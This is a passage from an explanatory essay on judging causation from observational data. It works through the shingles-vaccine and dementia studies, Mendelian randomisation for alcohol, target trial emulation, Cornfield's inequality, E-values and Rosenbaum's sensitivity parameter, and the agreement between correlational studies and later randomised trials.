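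This calculation relies on the assumption that the common cause affects both outcomes equally, rather than on randomisation. An objector can dispute that assumption, for example by arguing that cautious cyclists avoid fast roads, where head injuries are more common.

Finding no correlation with the control outcome is evidence only against rival explanations that would have produced one. In the 1920s Hill studied workers in Lancashire cotton mills and found that those in the dusty cardrooms had over three times as much respiratory illness as other workers, but no more illness of other kinds. General ill health can't explain that pattern. Heavier smoking might explain some of it, because smoking particularly harms the lungs.

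Researchers can also use a control exposure that shouldn't affect the outcome. *The truth about the shingles vaccine and dementia*, by the vaccinologist Munro, reports that in several datasets people who had the shingles vaccine later had less dementia, but a flu vaccine looked almost as protective. Munro infers that the studies were picking up differences between people who get vaccinated and people who don't. This is the most likely explanation, since people who get vaccinated tend to be healthier and wealthier. But some researchers suspect that vaccines in general protect the ageing brain through their effect on the immune system. If so, the flu vaccine is not a valid control.

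### A birthday that decided who was vaccinated

In a natural experiment, a rule, a date or an accident assigns exposure almost at random. In September 2013 the National Health Service in Wales began offering a shingles vaccine to older people. Those born on or after 2 September 1933 were eligible for at least a year, while those born earlier had already turned 80 and never became eligible. Doximity's *AAN 2026* (2026) reports that 0.01 per cent of people born a week too early ever had the vaccine, compared with 47.2 per cent of those born a week later. Being born a week later doesn't make people much richer or more health-conscious.

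Markus Eyting, Pascal Geldsetzer and colleagues used this rule in a 2025 Nature study. The method, called regression discontinuity, has three steps.

1. Compare everyone who was eligible with everyone who was not, whether or not they had the vaccine. Comparing the vaccinated with the unvaccinated would bring back the difference between people who accept vaccines and people who refuse them.
2. Allow for age, since older people develop more dementia. The researchers fit a trend line to the rates on each side of the cut-off date and measure the jump where the lines should meet.
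3. Divide that jump by the jump in vaccination, because only about half of the eligible people had the vaccine.

*The effect of shingles vaccination at different stages* (Xie, Eyting and colleagues, 2025), a later paper on the same population, shows how the last step works. Eligibility raised vaccination by 46 percentage points and reduced new diagnoses of mild cognitive impairment, which often precedes dementia, by 1.5 points over nine years. Dividing 1.5 by 0.46 gives a reduction of a little over 3 points from the vaccine itself, close to the 3.1 from the paper's fuller calculation.

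The Nature study used the records of 296,324 people. Vaccination reduced the chance of a dementia diagnosis over seven years by 3.5 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 0.6 to 7.1), according to CIDRAP's *Shingles vaccine recipients less likely to develop dementia, study shows*. That is a fifth fewer diagnoses than would otherwise have occurred.

Without randomisation, the comparison relies on two assumptions. Nothing else that affects dementia may change abruptly at the cut-off, and eligibility may affect dementia only through the vaccine. Income and diet vary too smoothly with birth date to break the first assumption, but another health programme with the same cut-off could, so Xie and colleagues looked for signs of one. The date of 2 September made no difference in the three birth years before 1933 or the three after. Eligible people didn't have fewer diagnoses of other common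 diseases or use other preventive care more. The researchers also compared people's health and care before the programme began. Only one of 36 comparisons, for heart disease, showed a significant difference, and chance alone would produce about two at the usual threshold.

These checks make an ordinary hidden common cause very unlikely. A better objection is that the study counted diagnoses in medical records, not dementia itself. Someone with shingles sees a doctor, who may notice that the patient is confused. A vaccine that prevents shingles might then prevent the diagnosis but not the dementia. This explanation seems too weak to account for the whole result, because only 14,465 people in the sample, about 5 per cent, had a shingles diagnosis in the seven years. Most of the shingles cases that the vaccine prevented would have had to lead to a dementia diagnosis.

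Xie and colleagues also studied deaths, whose recording depends less on who visits a doctor. Among 14,350 people who already had dementia, eligibility reduced deaths from dementia by 8.5 percentage points over nine years. But the interval runs from 0.6 to 18.5 points, and some other estimates are hard to believe. For women with dementia, the estimated reduction from having the vaccine was 52 points, although only 49 per cent of the whole group died of dementia.

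The most serious objection comes from England, which used the same vaccine and the same cut-off date. In 2026 Fergus Hamilton, George Davey Smith and colleagues applied the same design to 6.3 million people there. Prasad reports in *The Shingles vaccine DOES NOT reduce dementia in England* that eligibility reduced recorded shingles by 0.12 percentage points over eight years, or one fewer case for every 833 eligible people, but that there was no step in dementia at the cut-off.

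The English study used hospital records, which miss many cases of dementia. Munro thinks this is a weak defence of the Welsh finding, because the Welsh result is the same when the analysis uses only hospital records. The size of the expected effect also counts against the defence. If the vaccine cuts diagnoses by 3.5 percentage points and 47 per cent of eligible people have it, eligibility should cut them by about 1.6 points, which is 13 times the fall in shingles that the English study detected. Dementia is more common than shingles, so its rate is harder to measure precisely, and hospital records would shrink the effect, but some sign of an effect that large should have remained.

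Munro adds that researchers have a great deal of freedom in this kind of study, because they choose how many birth dates to include and what shape of trend line to fit. Prasad reports, however, that when the English team varied these choices in the Welsh data, the size of the effect changed but its direction did not. Studies with the same design found lower dementia rates elsewhere. In Australia, eligibility reduced diagnoses by 1.8 percentage points over 7.4 years, according to *Herpes zoster vaccination and dementia occurrence*. In Ontario, diagnoses were 2.0 percentage points lower over 5.5 years, according to CIDRAP's *Analysis adds evidence that shingles vaccine prevents or delays new-onset dementia*. But Geldsetzer's group produced all three positive results, and the large study by other researchers found no effect.

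So it is still unclear whether the vaccine prevents dementia. Geldsetzer himself wants a randomised trial. One is recruiting more than 100,000 people in Denmark, though it is testing a newer shingles vaccine.

### Genes that change how much people drink

Fisher suspected that smokers and non-smokers couldn't be compared because their genes differed. Epidemiologists now use genetic differences to make fairer comparisons, in a method called Mendelian randomisation. A parent has two copies of most genes and passes on one of them at random. If a variant makes people drink less, inheritance separates people who will tend to drink more from people who will tend to drink less, before income, diet or illness can affect which group they are in.

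The steps resemble those for the Welsh birthdays. Researchers find a variant that affects the exposure, compare disease among people with and without it, and divide the difference in disease by the difference in exposure. They must assume that the variant affects the disease only through the exposure, and that it is not more common in groups whose health differs for other reasons, such as people from different regions.

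The method suits alcohol because the ordinary evidence is hard to interpret. Many studies have found less cardiovascular disease among moderate drinkers than among non-drinkers. But some non-drinkers gave up alcohol because they were ill, which would be reverse causation, and moderate drinkers may be richer or exercise more.

Iona Millwood and colleagues (2019), in *Conventional and genetic evidence on alcohol and vascular disease aetiology*, studied 512,715 adults in ten areas of China and had genetic data for 161,498 of them. They used two genetic variants common in East Asia, the stronger of which slows the removal of a toxic substance that the body makes from alcohol. Drinking therefore causes flushing and nausea in carriers, and most of them drink little. The researchers used the variants and the area where a man lived to predict average intakes, which ranged from 4 to 256 grams of alcohol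 a week. A standard drink contains roughly 10 grams.

Men who reported drinking about 100 grams of alcohol a week had fewer strokes and heart attacks than either non-drinkers or heavier drinkers. The advantage for stroke disappeared when drinking was estimated from the men's genes instead of their reports. In the genetic estimates, each extra 280 grams a week multiplied the risk of ischaemic stroke (caused by a blocked artery) by 1.27 and the risk of a bleed in the brain by 1.58. If the risk rises by the same proportion with every gram, drinking 100 grams a week raises these two risks by about 9 and 18 per cent.

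Chinese women provided a negative control, because they carry the same variants but only 2 per cent of them drank in most weeks. If the variants affected the arteries by a route that didn't involve alcohol, women whose genes predicted more drinking should also have had more strokes, but they didn't.

This is strong evidence that alcohol causes strokes and that much of the apparent benefit of moderate drinking is not causal, but it is weaker evidence about the effect of one drink a day. The variants predict a group's average intake. A group averages 100 grams a week if every man drinks 100 grams, or if one man in four drinks 400 and the rest drink nothing. A benefit only at low intakes would appear in the first group but not in the second. Only a third of the men drank in most weeks, so the groups were closer to the second kind.

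The study also does not rule out a small effect on heart attacks. Each extra 280 grams a week multiplied the risk by 0.96, with a confidence interval from 0.78 to 1.18. Under the same assumption about proportions, the effect of 100 grams a week could range from lowering the risk by about 8 per cent to raising it by about 6 per cent.

Another objection is that carriers who drink are exposed to more of the toxic substance from each glass, so the variant may change how much harm each drink does as well as how much people drink. The results for women can't rule this out, because it would affect only people who drink.

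Kiran Biddinger and colleagues tried to estimate the cardiovascular risk at each level of drinking among 371,463 people in Britain (*Association of Habitual Alcohol Intake With Risk of Cardiovascular Disease*, 2022). Light and moderate drinkers had healthier habits than people who didn't drink, and adjusting for those habits reduced their apparent advantage. A genetic analysis found little extra risk from light drinking and a steep rise at higher intakes.

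To draw that curve, the researchers had to compare the variants' effects among people who drank different amounts. Some of the researchers behind the English shingles study later tested this kind of method on body weight and vitamin D. In *Non-linear Mendelian randomization* (2024), Hamilton and colleagues used age and sex as negative controls, because neither weight nor vitamin D can change them, but the method still produced apparent effects on age and sex. The lower end of the alcohol curve is therefore doubtful. There is little reason to take up moderate drinking for the heart, but the genetic evidence has not excluded a small benefit.

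### Copying the trial that nobody ran

Most exposures have no birthday rule or gene. For these, researchers can use target trial emulation, in which they use existing records to imitate the trial they would have liked to run. *Target trial emulation*, a guide to the method, describes three steps: stating the causal question, writing the trial's protocol, and reproducing it in the data. The protocol specifies who is eligible, which treatments are compared, how people are assigned to them, when follow-up starts, which outcomes count and how to analyse them.

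Even the guide's first step, describing a trial that would answer the question, can show that the question is vague. To measure the effect of body weight on heart disease, a trial couldn't assign people a weight, but it could assign them a diet, a drug or an operation, and each might affect the heart differently. "Does obesity cause heart disease?" then becomes a question about something a patient could do.

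Writing the protocol also prevents timing errors. Suppose 1,000 people without dementia enter nursing homes, and 10 of them develop it each month. After six months, half of the 940 who are still free of dementia get a vaccine that has no effect on it. In the next six months, 30 of the 470 vaccinated people develop dementia, as do 30 of the 470 who declined. A careless researcher compares everyone who was ever vaccinated with everyone who was not. The rate is 6 per cent among the vaccinated, but 17 per cent (90 of 530) in the other group, because that group includes the 60 people who developed dementia before anyone was vaccinated. The vaccine therefore seems to prevent nearly two-thirds of dementia cases. Epidemiologists call this immortal time bias, because people had to remain free of dementia for six months to be counted as vaccinated.

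A trial would assign people to groups on admission and start following them then. *Effects of recombinant shingles vaccination on incident dementia* imitates such a trial using the records of newly admitted residents of American nursing homes. The researchers duplicated the record of each resident aged 66 or over without dementia, then assigned one copy to vaccination within a year and the other to no vaccination. They followed each copy for up to four years but dropped it once what the person did no longer fit its assignment. They then gave extra weight to the remaining copies that resembled the dropped ones.

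In the invented example, each group now starts with 1,000 copies and includes the 60 early cases. At six months the researchers drop 470 copies from each group and count each remaining copy twice. The 30 later cases in each group count as 60, so both groups have 120 cases in 1,000, or 12 per cent, and the false benefit disappears.

The weighting works only if people with the same recorded characteristics who accepted and declined the vaccine would have had the same risk of dementia without it. This assumption replaces randomisation, and it is the most vulnerable part of the method. Residents who accept a vaccine may be more alert, or have families who visit more often, and insurance claims don't record either. An emulation also can't reproduce the effect of a placebo group, because everyone in the records knew whether they were getting the vaccine. Some emulations have agreed closely with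 real trials, but others have not.

The guide cites reviews which found that many studies described as target trial emulations never specified the trial they were copying. In 2025 Aidan Cashin, Harrison Hansford and colleagues published a reporting guideline called TARGET, short for *Transparent Reporting of Observational Studies Emulating a Target Trial*. Researchers who follow its 21 items set out the trial's protocol, explain how they matched each part of it to the data, and state the assumptions that their causal conclusion requires. A study that follows all 21 can still have a hidden common cause, but the researchers will have listed the characteristics they allowed for, so an objector can name one that is missing, such as how often a resident's family visits.

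## Calculating how strong a hidden common cause would have to be

Suppose vaccinated nursing-home residents develop less dementia, and an objector suggests that frequent family visits are the real reason. Researchers can't check this from insurance claims, but they can calculate how much more common frequent visits would have to be among the vaccinated, and how much they would have to reduce the risk of dementia, to explain the whole result. If the answer is implausibly large, the objection fails even without data on visits. Statisticians call this a sensitivity analysis. *Challenges in Statistics* (2025), a review of causal inference, traces the method to a 1959 paper on smoking by Jerome Cornfield and five colleagues.

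### Cornfield's inequality

Cornfield supposed that cigarettes were harmless and that something like Fisher's genotype caused both smoking and lung cancer. He then asked how common that factor would have to be. His argument covers any hidden factor that people either have or don't have.

Let f₁ be the share of smokers who have the factor and f₀ the share of non-smokers who do. Let r₁ be the risk of lung cancer for people with the factor and r₀ the risk for people without it, whether or not they smoke. A study would then find a relative risk of

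RR = [f₁r₁ + (1 − f₁)r₀] ÷ [f₀r₁ + (1 − f₀)r₀].

If nobody without the factor ever gets lung cancer, r₀ is zero and the relative risk is simply f₁/f₀. If some of them do, we add (1 − f₁)r₀ to the top and (1 − f₀)r₀ to the bottom. A larger share of non-smokers than of smokers lack the factor, so the bottom grows by more and the relative risk falls. The relative risk can therefore never be greater than f₁/f₀, so a hidden factor can explain a relative risk of nine only if it is at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers.

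That excludes many candidates. If 12 per cent of non-smokers have some trait, it can't be the explanation, because 108 per cent of smokers would need to have it. Even a ninefold difference is usually not enough. Suppose 900 of 1,000 smokers and 100 of 1,000 non-smokers have the factor, and that it raises the risk of lung cancer from 1 per cent to 10. There will be 91 cases among the smokers and 19 among the non-smokers, a relative risk of only 4.8. Cornfield's group put the relative risk for heavy smokers at about 60 (Zwahlen, 2009, *Cornfield on cigarette smoking and lung cancer and how to assess causality*), so at most one non-smoker in 60 could have a factor that explained it.

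Leppälä (2023), in *Sensitivity Analysis on Odds Ratios*, writes that Cornfield's paper dealt Fisher's hypothesis "a deathblow". The inequality alone could not refute the hypothesis, because a gene carried by 90 per cent of smokers and 10 per cent of non-smokers is logically possible. Cornfield's group also had to judge that such a gene was implausible, and pointed out that nobody had suggested a candidate.

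Cornfield's group wrote in their summary that the hidden factor's link with lung cancer would have to be at least as strong as that of cigarettes. But Poole points out in *On the Origin of Risk Relativism* that Cornfield had proved this only for the factor's link with smoking. The claim about lung cancer is also true. The smokers' risk can't be higher than r₁, and the non-smokers' risk can't be lower than r₀, so the relative risk can't be greater than r₁/r₀. A hidden factor therefore can't explain a relative risk larger than the weaker of its two links. The chromosome 15 variants, with an odds ratio of 1.7, could not explain a ninefold risk even if every smoker had them and no non-smoker did.

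### Bad temper and heart disease

Abraham Lilienfeld, one of Cornfield's co-authors, looked for personality traits that might be the hidden factor. He asked people whether they ever felt like smashing things for no good reason. Eighteen of 903 smokers answered "very often", compared with 7 of 903 non-smokers, so this answer was 2.6 times as common among smokers. That ratio is much too small to explain smokers' higher rate of lung cancer. But smokers died of coronary artery disease at only 1.7 times the rate of non-smokers, and Lilienfeld thought a trait like this might explain that difference.

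Poole shows that subtracting the risks would have given a different answer. If smoking has no effect, the difference in risk between smokers and non-smokers is (f₁ − f₀) × (r₁ − r₀). The second bracket can't be more than 1, so the factor must be more common among smokers by at least the difference in risk. In a large American study, about 3.2 per cent of smokers and 1.9 per cent of non-smokers died of coronary disease over 44 months, a difference of 1.3 percentage points. Bad temper was only 1.2 points more common among smokers, so it would not quite have explained the difference even if every bad-tempered man had died of heart disease. If bad temper only trebled the risk, it would have made the smokers' death rate about 2 per cent higher than the non-smokers', but the actual rate was 70 per cent higher.

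Poole suspects that researchers' preference for ratios delayed agreement that smoking causes heart disease, which the US Surgeon General did not state without qualification until 1979. Even if he is wrong about that, his arithmetic is useful, especially for common outcomes. If 88 per cent of the exposed and 34 per cent of the unexposed fall ill, the relative risk is only 2.6, but a hidden factor would have to be over 50 percentage points more common among the exposed to explain the difference.

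### The E-value

Cornfield's inequality limits each link separately. Ding and VanderWeele (2015), in *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions*, limit what the two can do together. Suppose a hidden factor is A times as common among the exposed as among the unexposed, and multiplies the risk of the outcome by B. The largest relative risk it can produce by itself is

(A × B) ÷ (A + B − 1).

For a factor that people either have or lack, we can find this limit by imagining the case most favourable to the objector, in which every exposed person has the factor and so does a share 1/A of the unexposed. If the risk without the factor is 1 unit, the exposed have a risk of B. The unexposed have an average risk of B/A + (1 − 1/A), which equals (A + B − 1)/A. Dividing the risk of the exposed by that of the unexposed gives the formula. Ding and VanderWeele prove that the limit also holds for factors with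 many levels and for several factors at once, if A and B are the largest ratios between any two levels.

They use the example of a study that found a relative risk of 10.73 for smoking and lung cancer. A factor that was 10.73 times as common among smokers as among nonsmokers and multiplied the risk of cancer by 10.73 would satisfy both of the older conditions, but it could produce a relative risk of at most 5.63. Smoking would still have to multiply the risk by at least 10.73 ÷ 5.63, or 1.9.

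The E-value, which VanderWeele and Ding introduced in 2017, reduces the two links to one number by supposing that they are equally strong. If A and B both equal E, then E² ÷ (2E − 1) must be at least as large as the observed relative risk. Solving for the smallest such E gives

E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1)).

If one link is weaker than E, the other has to be stronger. The last two columns of this table show how much more common the factor would have to be among the exposed, each assuming a different effect of the factor on the outcome.

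| Observed relative risk | E-value | If the factor trebles the risk | If it multiplies the risk by ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 17.5 | Impossible | 81 times as common |
| 2 | 3.4 | 4 times | 2.25 times |
| 1.3 | 1.9 | 1.5 times | 1.34 times |

To explain a relative risk of 9, the objector needs a factor that multiplies the risk of the disease by 17.5, is 17.5 times as common among the exposed, and has gone unnoticed. A relative risk of 2 requires a factor that more than triples the risk and is more than three times as common among the exposed. Most diseases have few such factors, and researchers often know what they are. A much weaker factor can explain a relative risk of 1.3. If a factor doubles the risk and 60 per cent of the exposed have it, compared with 20 per cent of everyone else, it produces a relative risk of 1.33 by itself. Income or general health could easily be that strong.

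The E-value is a minimum, so a factor that reaches it may still not explain the whole association. A factor with both links at 17.5 produces a relative risk of 9 only if every smoker has it. If half of smokers have it, the relative risk is 6.3. In *Technical Considerations in the Use of the E-Value*, VanderWeele, Ding and Mathur (2019) recommend avoiding the E-value when the suspected factor is known to be rare, because it then greatly exaggerates what the factor could do. Bad temper is an example of such a factor.

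For an exposure that seems to protect people, one divides 1 by the relative risk before using the formula, so 0.5 becomes 2. Many studies report odds ratios, which are close to relative risks only for uncommon outcomes. When at least 15 per cent of people have the outcome, *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies* recommends taking the square root of the odds ratio first. An odds ratio of 4 for a common outcome then gives an E-value of 3.4, rather than the 7.5 it would give without the square root.

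### Allowing for chance, and for smaller effects

An estimated relative risk may be too high by chance, so VanderWeele and colleagues recommend also calculating the E-value for the end of the confidence interval nearest to no effect. The two results can differ greatly. Zhang and Small discuss a 1987 study in which pregnant women who consumed 150 to 300 milligrams of caffeine a day were 2.3 times as likely to have a baby of low birth weight as women who consumed none. The E-value for that estimate is 4.0, but the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 1.1 to 5.2, and the E-value for 1.1 is only 1.1 + √(1.1 × 0.1), or 1.4.

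The researchers had allowed for smoking, alcohol and marijuana, but not for other factors such as cocaine. Weak confounding by such a factor would have been enough to make the result inconclusive. A later trial randomly assigned women who drank at least three cups of coffee a day to switch to decaffeinated coffee or carry on as before, and switching had no effect on birth weight. By contrast, the study that matched heavy smokers with similar non-smokers found a relative risk of 9.17, with a lower limit of 5.04. The E-value for that limit is still 9.6.

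A decision may also depend on a threshold other than no effect. Suppose a precaution is worth its cost only if the exposure raises the risk by at least half, and a study finds a relative risk of 2.5. To find how strong a hidden factor would have to be for the true relative risk to be only 1.5, we divide 2.5 by 1.5 and put the result, 1.67, into the formula. The required strength is 2.7, compared with 4.4 to explain away the whole correlation. A hidden factor of strength 3 could therefore make the precaution a waste of money even though it couldn't account for the whole correlation.

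### Rosenbaum's parameter

Paul Rosenbaum's method, which is older than the E-value, suits studies that match each exposed person with a similar unexposed one. In a study of smoking, if matching has made two people truly alike, each was equally likely to be the smoker. Rosenbaum's parameter Γ (gamma) measures how far from equal their chances might be. If Γ is 2, a hidden factor may have given one of them up to twice the other's odds of smoking. The researcher raises Γ until chance and the hidden factor together could plausibly have produced the result.

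*Stochastic Sensitivity Analysis for Matched Observational Studies* (Lin, Fogarty and Xu, 2026) applies this to the same matched pairs of smokers and non-smokers. In 122 pairs, exactly one of the two men died of lung cancer, and in 110 of those it was the smoker. If smoking were harmless and Γ were 1, we would expect it to be the smoker in about 61. The result stops being statistically significant when Γ reaches 5.6. With Γ that high, even if smoking were harmless, the man who died could have had up to an 85 per cent chance of being the smoker. We would then expect the smoker to be the one who died in up to 103 or 104 pairs, and a count of 110 or more would occur up to about one time in twenty.

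The calculation assumes the strongest possible link between the hidden factor and cancer, in which every man who died has the factor and his partner never does. No known gene comes close to that. Lin and colleagues also try a milder assumption, that everyone's chance of having the factor is between 10 and 90 per cent. Γ then has to reach 14.5. Values of Γ are ratios of odds, so we can't compare them directly with E-values. If one person has a 70 per cent chance of exposure and another a 30 per cent chance, the ratio of their odds is 5.4, but the first is only 2.3 times as likely to be exposed.

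### Is a factor that strong plausible?

A sensitivity analysis calculates how strong a hidden common cause would have to be, but someone still has to judge whether anything that strong exists. VanderWeele and colleagues decline to say what counts as a large E-value, because it depends on the subject. Several known risk factors multiply the risk of suicide by five or even ten, so an E-value of 2 does little to rule out a hidden common cause in a study of suicide. It does more in a study of deaths from all causes, where such strong factors are rarer.

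Researchers can compare a hidden factor with factors they did measure. Zhang and Small use a study of women whose brother or sister had died while they were growing up. These women had on average 0.52 fewer years of education than other women, after adjustment for their parents' education and many other factors. A disability might have contributed to the sibling's death and also affected the survivor's schooling, but the researchers did not know whether the sibling had been disabled. They did know whether the mother had given birth as a teenager, which was associated with 0.23 fewer years of education. If a sibling's disability affects schooling no more than that, it can't explain a gap of 0.52 years. But the gap could be as small as 0.34 years, and the effect of a teenage birth as large as 0.38, so the comparison is not conclusive.

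Comparison with measured factors works badly if the researchers failed to measure the most important ones. In 1976 Ewan Cameron and Linus Pauling compared 100 terminal cancer patients who took large doses of vitamin C with 1,000 who didn't. The patients on vitamin C lived about 160 days longer on average, with a lower limit of 100 days, while the others survived about 50 days. Cameron and Pauling had not allowed for the stage of the disease or how far it had spread. William DeWys of the National Cancer Institute found evidence that doctors had declared the vitamin C patients terminally ill much earlier in their illness. Counting from an earlier point makes survival seem longer, whatever patients take, and could explain a gap that seems too large to come from an ordinary difference between patients. Randomised trials later found no benefit.

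Researchers who had looked up what predicts cancer survival would have known that stage was missing. In *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values*, VanderWeele and Mathur (2020) therefore want researchers to name the most likely hidden factors. Researchers can then compare the E-value with how strongly those factors were associated with the exposure and the outcome in earlier studies, or with the same associations for the factors they measured.

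### Objections to the E-value

Some critics complain that an E-value is only the relative risk in another form. It doesn't show whether a suitable hidden factor exists, and two studies with the same relative risk have the same E-value even if one measured fifty characteristics and the other measured none. VanderWeele and colleagues agree that it adds no information, but reply that few people can do the conversion in their heads. They compare two imaginary studies that both find a relative risk of 1.18, one with a lower limit of 1.04 and the other with 1.12. Most readers would treat them alike, but the E-values for those limits are 1.24 and 1.49. VanderWeele continued the argument in a later reply, *Are Greenland, Ioannidis and Poole opposed to the Cornfield conditions?* (2021), whose title names three of the critics.

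The defence is sound within its limits, but researchers often report an E-value without interpreting it properly. VanderWeele and Mathur discuss a survey of 87 articles that reported E-values. Only 34 named a specific factor that might be missing, and 33 gave no E-value for the confidence limit. Among the articles that described hidden factors as unlikely to affect their results, at least a quarter had an E-value of 1 for that limit, which means that chance alone could explain the finding. *Association between the serum uric acid-to-creatinine ratio index and the risk of preeclampsia*, a study of older pregnant women, calls its result "moderately robust" with an E-value of 1.73, or 1.46 for the limit, but no agreed scale defines 1.73 as moderate. However, 52 of 69 comparable articles without E-values did not discuss hidden factors.

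Several weak factors can also combine to produce a strong association. Suppose that each of several independent factors doubles the risk and is present in 60 per cent of the exposed and 40 per cent of the unexposed. One such factor produces a relative risk of only 1.14, two produce 1.31 and six produce 2.2, but it takes seventeen to reach 9. The formula still holds if we treat all the factors as one, but a large E-value is then less impressive. VanderWeele and colleagues give the example of age, income, health and country. Someone old, poor and frail in a country at war could easily have five times the risk of death of someone young, rich and healthy in a safe one.

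They answer that researchers who know of several important unmeasured factors should find better data. That is good advice for researchers, but a patient or a regulator may have to decide before anyone collects better data. Either can at least ask how many separate factors the objector needs, and whether they would all bias the result in the same direction.

The E-value also covers only hidden common causes. In the invented questionnaire about breast implants, the women who replied had a relative risk of 1.7 purely because of who chose to reply. The E-value for that is 2.8, even though there was no common cause. Researchers have to test for selection separately. When the statistician Joseph Berkson suggested that the studies of smoking had enrolled unusual people, Cornfield's group replied that differences caused by selection should have faded over time. Zwahlen notes that the link with lung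 cancer had instead grown stronger.

Measurement errors can make an E-value too high or too low. If sick people exaggerate their past exposure, the correlation will be too strong and its E-value too high. But errors that are equally common in all groups usually weaken the correlation, as *Epidemiology, Public Health, and the Rhetoric of False Positives* points out. Poole gives an example in which 2 per cent of exposed people and 1 per cent of the others have a disease, and doctors wrongly diagnose it in 2 per cent of the healthy people in each group. The recorded rates are then about 4 and 3 per cent. The relative risk falls from 2 to 1.3, and the E-value from 3.4 to 1.9, although the amount of confounding hasn't changed.

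### Large and small correlations

Cornfield's result excludes only weak hidden factors, whereas random assignment deals with hidden factors of any strength. Milo Schield, who wants introductory statistics courses to teach the result, is therefore too generous when he considers it as important for observational studies as random assignment is for experiments. But excluding weak factors may be enough when the correlation is large. If researchers have measured the main known causes of a disease and still find a ninefold risk, someone who says "correlation does not imply causation" is claiming that there is a very strong undiscovered cause that closely tracks the exposure, and we should ask them what it might be.

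When a correlation is small, the calculation usually supports the objection, because many ordinary differences between people could produce a relative risk of 1.3. But a real cause with a small effect would also produce a small relative risk, so a small one doesn't rule out causation. Jan Vandenbroucke, whom Schield quotes, complains that people have turned Cornfield's argument around to dismiss any relative risk below 3.

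In 1995 the journalist Gary Taubes used a similar threshold in an article in Science that questioned many findings in epidemiology. *Epidemiology beyond its limits* re-examined 41 of the correlations that Taubes had suggested were false. Health agencies and other experts now widely regard 11 of them as causal. Ten of those had a relative risk below 3, so anyone who had used the threshold as a test of truth would have rejected them.

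A correlation is stronger evidence of causation when it is large compared with the biases that could plausibly affect it. Zhang and Small describe a study of people who had lost a spouse or child in a car crash four to seven years earlier. The researchers made the comparison fairer by including only crashes for which the driver was not responsible. Of the bereaved, 31 per cent had recently been unable to shake off low moods on at least three days in a week, compared with 10 per cent of similar people who were renewing a driving licence. The lower confidence limit for the difference was only 6 percentage points, but being hit by someone else's car is largely a matter of luck, so it is hard to see what else would have made these families even 6 points more prone to depression.

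## How often correlations have agreed with later randomised trials

After calculating how strong a hidden common cause would have to be to explain a correlation, we must still judge how likely such a cause is. Earlier correlations that were later tested in randomised trials can help with that. The share of similar correlations for which the trial found the same effect is a sensible starting probability that a trial would do so for a new one.

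It is hard to decide which correlations are similar, and how a correlation was found matters. Gelman points out that it is weaker evidence if someone went looking for a pattern and then picked two variables that showed it. Suppose one researcher tests a single food that has a 20 per cent chance of causing a disease, while another tests 200 foods, of which 4 cause it. Both studies detect 80 per cent of real causes, and chance produces a correlation for 5 per cent of harmless foods. If the first researcher finds a correlation, it has an 80 per cent chance of being real. The second can expect about 3 real correlations and 10 false ones, so each has only about a 25 per cent chance of being real, although the published results would look the same. Hidden common causes would lower both figures.

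### Gwern's case for a low starting probability

Gwern's *Why Correlation Usually ≠ Causation* begins with a finding by the psychologists Paul Meehl and David Lykken, who compared 15 facts about 57,000 Minnesota school-leavers and found that all 105 pairs were significantly correlated. Gwern gives examples in a discussion of a post by the LessWrong contributor Daecaneus. Only children were nearly twice as likely to be Presbyterian as Baptist. More than half of the Episcopalians usually liked school, compared with 45 per cent of the Lutherans, though nobody expects that converting would make a Lutheran child like school more.

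Meehl measured this, but his finding is about very large samples. With 57,000 people, a correlation of only 0.008 is statistically significant. Most people making a decision are looking at a much stronger association, such as a doubled risk. Gwern accepts that a correlation that is large for its field is more likely to be causal.

Gwern next argues that indirect links outnumber direct ones. Ilya Shpitser showed how to prove part of this by drawing each direct effect as an arrow. One variable causes another if a path of arrows leads from the first to the second. Two variables will usually correlate if one causes the other or if both have a common cause. The pairs connected in these ways therefore include every causal pair, along with many that only share a common cause.

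Gwern could not prove that the causal share shrinks as networks grow, and in a chain it stays at 100 per cent. It does shrink in a branching network, where one cause has two effects, each of those has two more, and so on. With 7 variables, 10 of the 21 pairs are causal, or 48 per cent. With 63 variables the share is 13 per cent, and with 1,023 it is under 2 per cent.

Gwern proposed simulating random networks of increasing size and predicted that the share of connected pairs that are causal would fall towards zero, but reported no result. We can calculate the share for a simple version, in which the variables have a fixed order and arrows run at random from earlier ones to later ones. In a very large network with one arrow per variable, about 35 per cent of connected pairs are causal. With two arrows per variable, about 7 per cent are. These figures barely change as the network grows further.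 Adding many more arrows eventually raises the share again, because nearly every early variable then affects nearly every later one, directly or indirectly, even if only weakly. So Gwern's conjecture is right for some networks and wrong for others, and nobody knows which kind best describes human health or the economy.

Daecaneus reaches a similar conclusion with a simpler argument. Any true cause is correlated with many other things, and most of those will correlate with the outcome too. If all we know is that something correlates with the outcome, it is probably one of these other things rather than the cause. The true cause will usually correlate with the outcome more strongly than they do, which is a reason to distrust weak correlations.

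Gwern thinks the chance that either of two random variables causes the other is closer to 1 per cent than to the two-thirds that people get by treating the three explanations as equally likely. But doctors and regulators usually consider claims for which someone has already proposed a mechanism, excluded reverse causation and adjusted for the obvious common causes. Gwern argues that trials show that far more than one in ten of these claims are wrong.

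How much higher is less clear. In the essay, Gwern says that the best correlational research "struggles to outperform a coin flip" in predicting trial results. But in describing a collection of such comparisons, Gwern says that correlation and causation differ "a large fraction of the time (although probably not a majority)". Even the more pessimistic statement would put the starting probability of a well-studied claim near 50 per cent, far above the 1 per cent for random pairs.

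### Job programmes without their control group

Gwern's main numerical example comes from the National Supported Work Demonstration, an American programme of the 1970s. It provided jobs lasting 9 to 18 months to people who had trouble finding work, such as mothers on welfare and former prisoners. Because the organisers chose participants at random from the qualified applicants, economists knew how much the programme raised earnings. They could ignore the randomised control group, build a comparison group from national surveys, and see whether the usual statistical adjustments produced the same result.

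Robert LaLonde published one such test in 1986. In the trial, the programme raised men's yearly earnings by $886, but estimates from survey data tended to show a loss. Fraker and Maynard (1987), in *The Adequacy of Comparison Group Designs for Evaluations of Employment-Related Programs*, found that their estimates depended on the comparison group and statistical model they chose. They saw no way to know in advance which combination would be right. By Gwern's count, none of the 12 estimates in one part of their comparison came reasonably close to the trial's result, and 4 of the 12 in another part did.

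These figures don't give a starting probability of 0 or 33 per cent, because the 24 estimates are different analyses of the same programme rather than 24 separate correlations. The count also measures whether an estimate was about the right size, which is a harder test than whether the programme had any effect.

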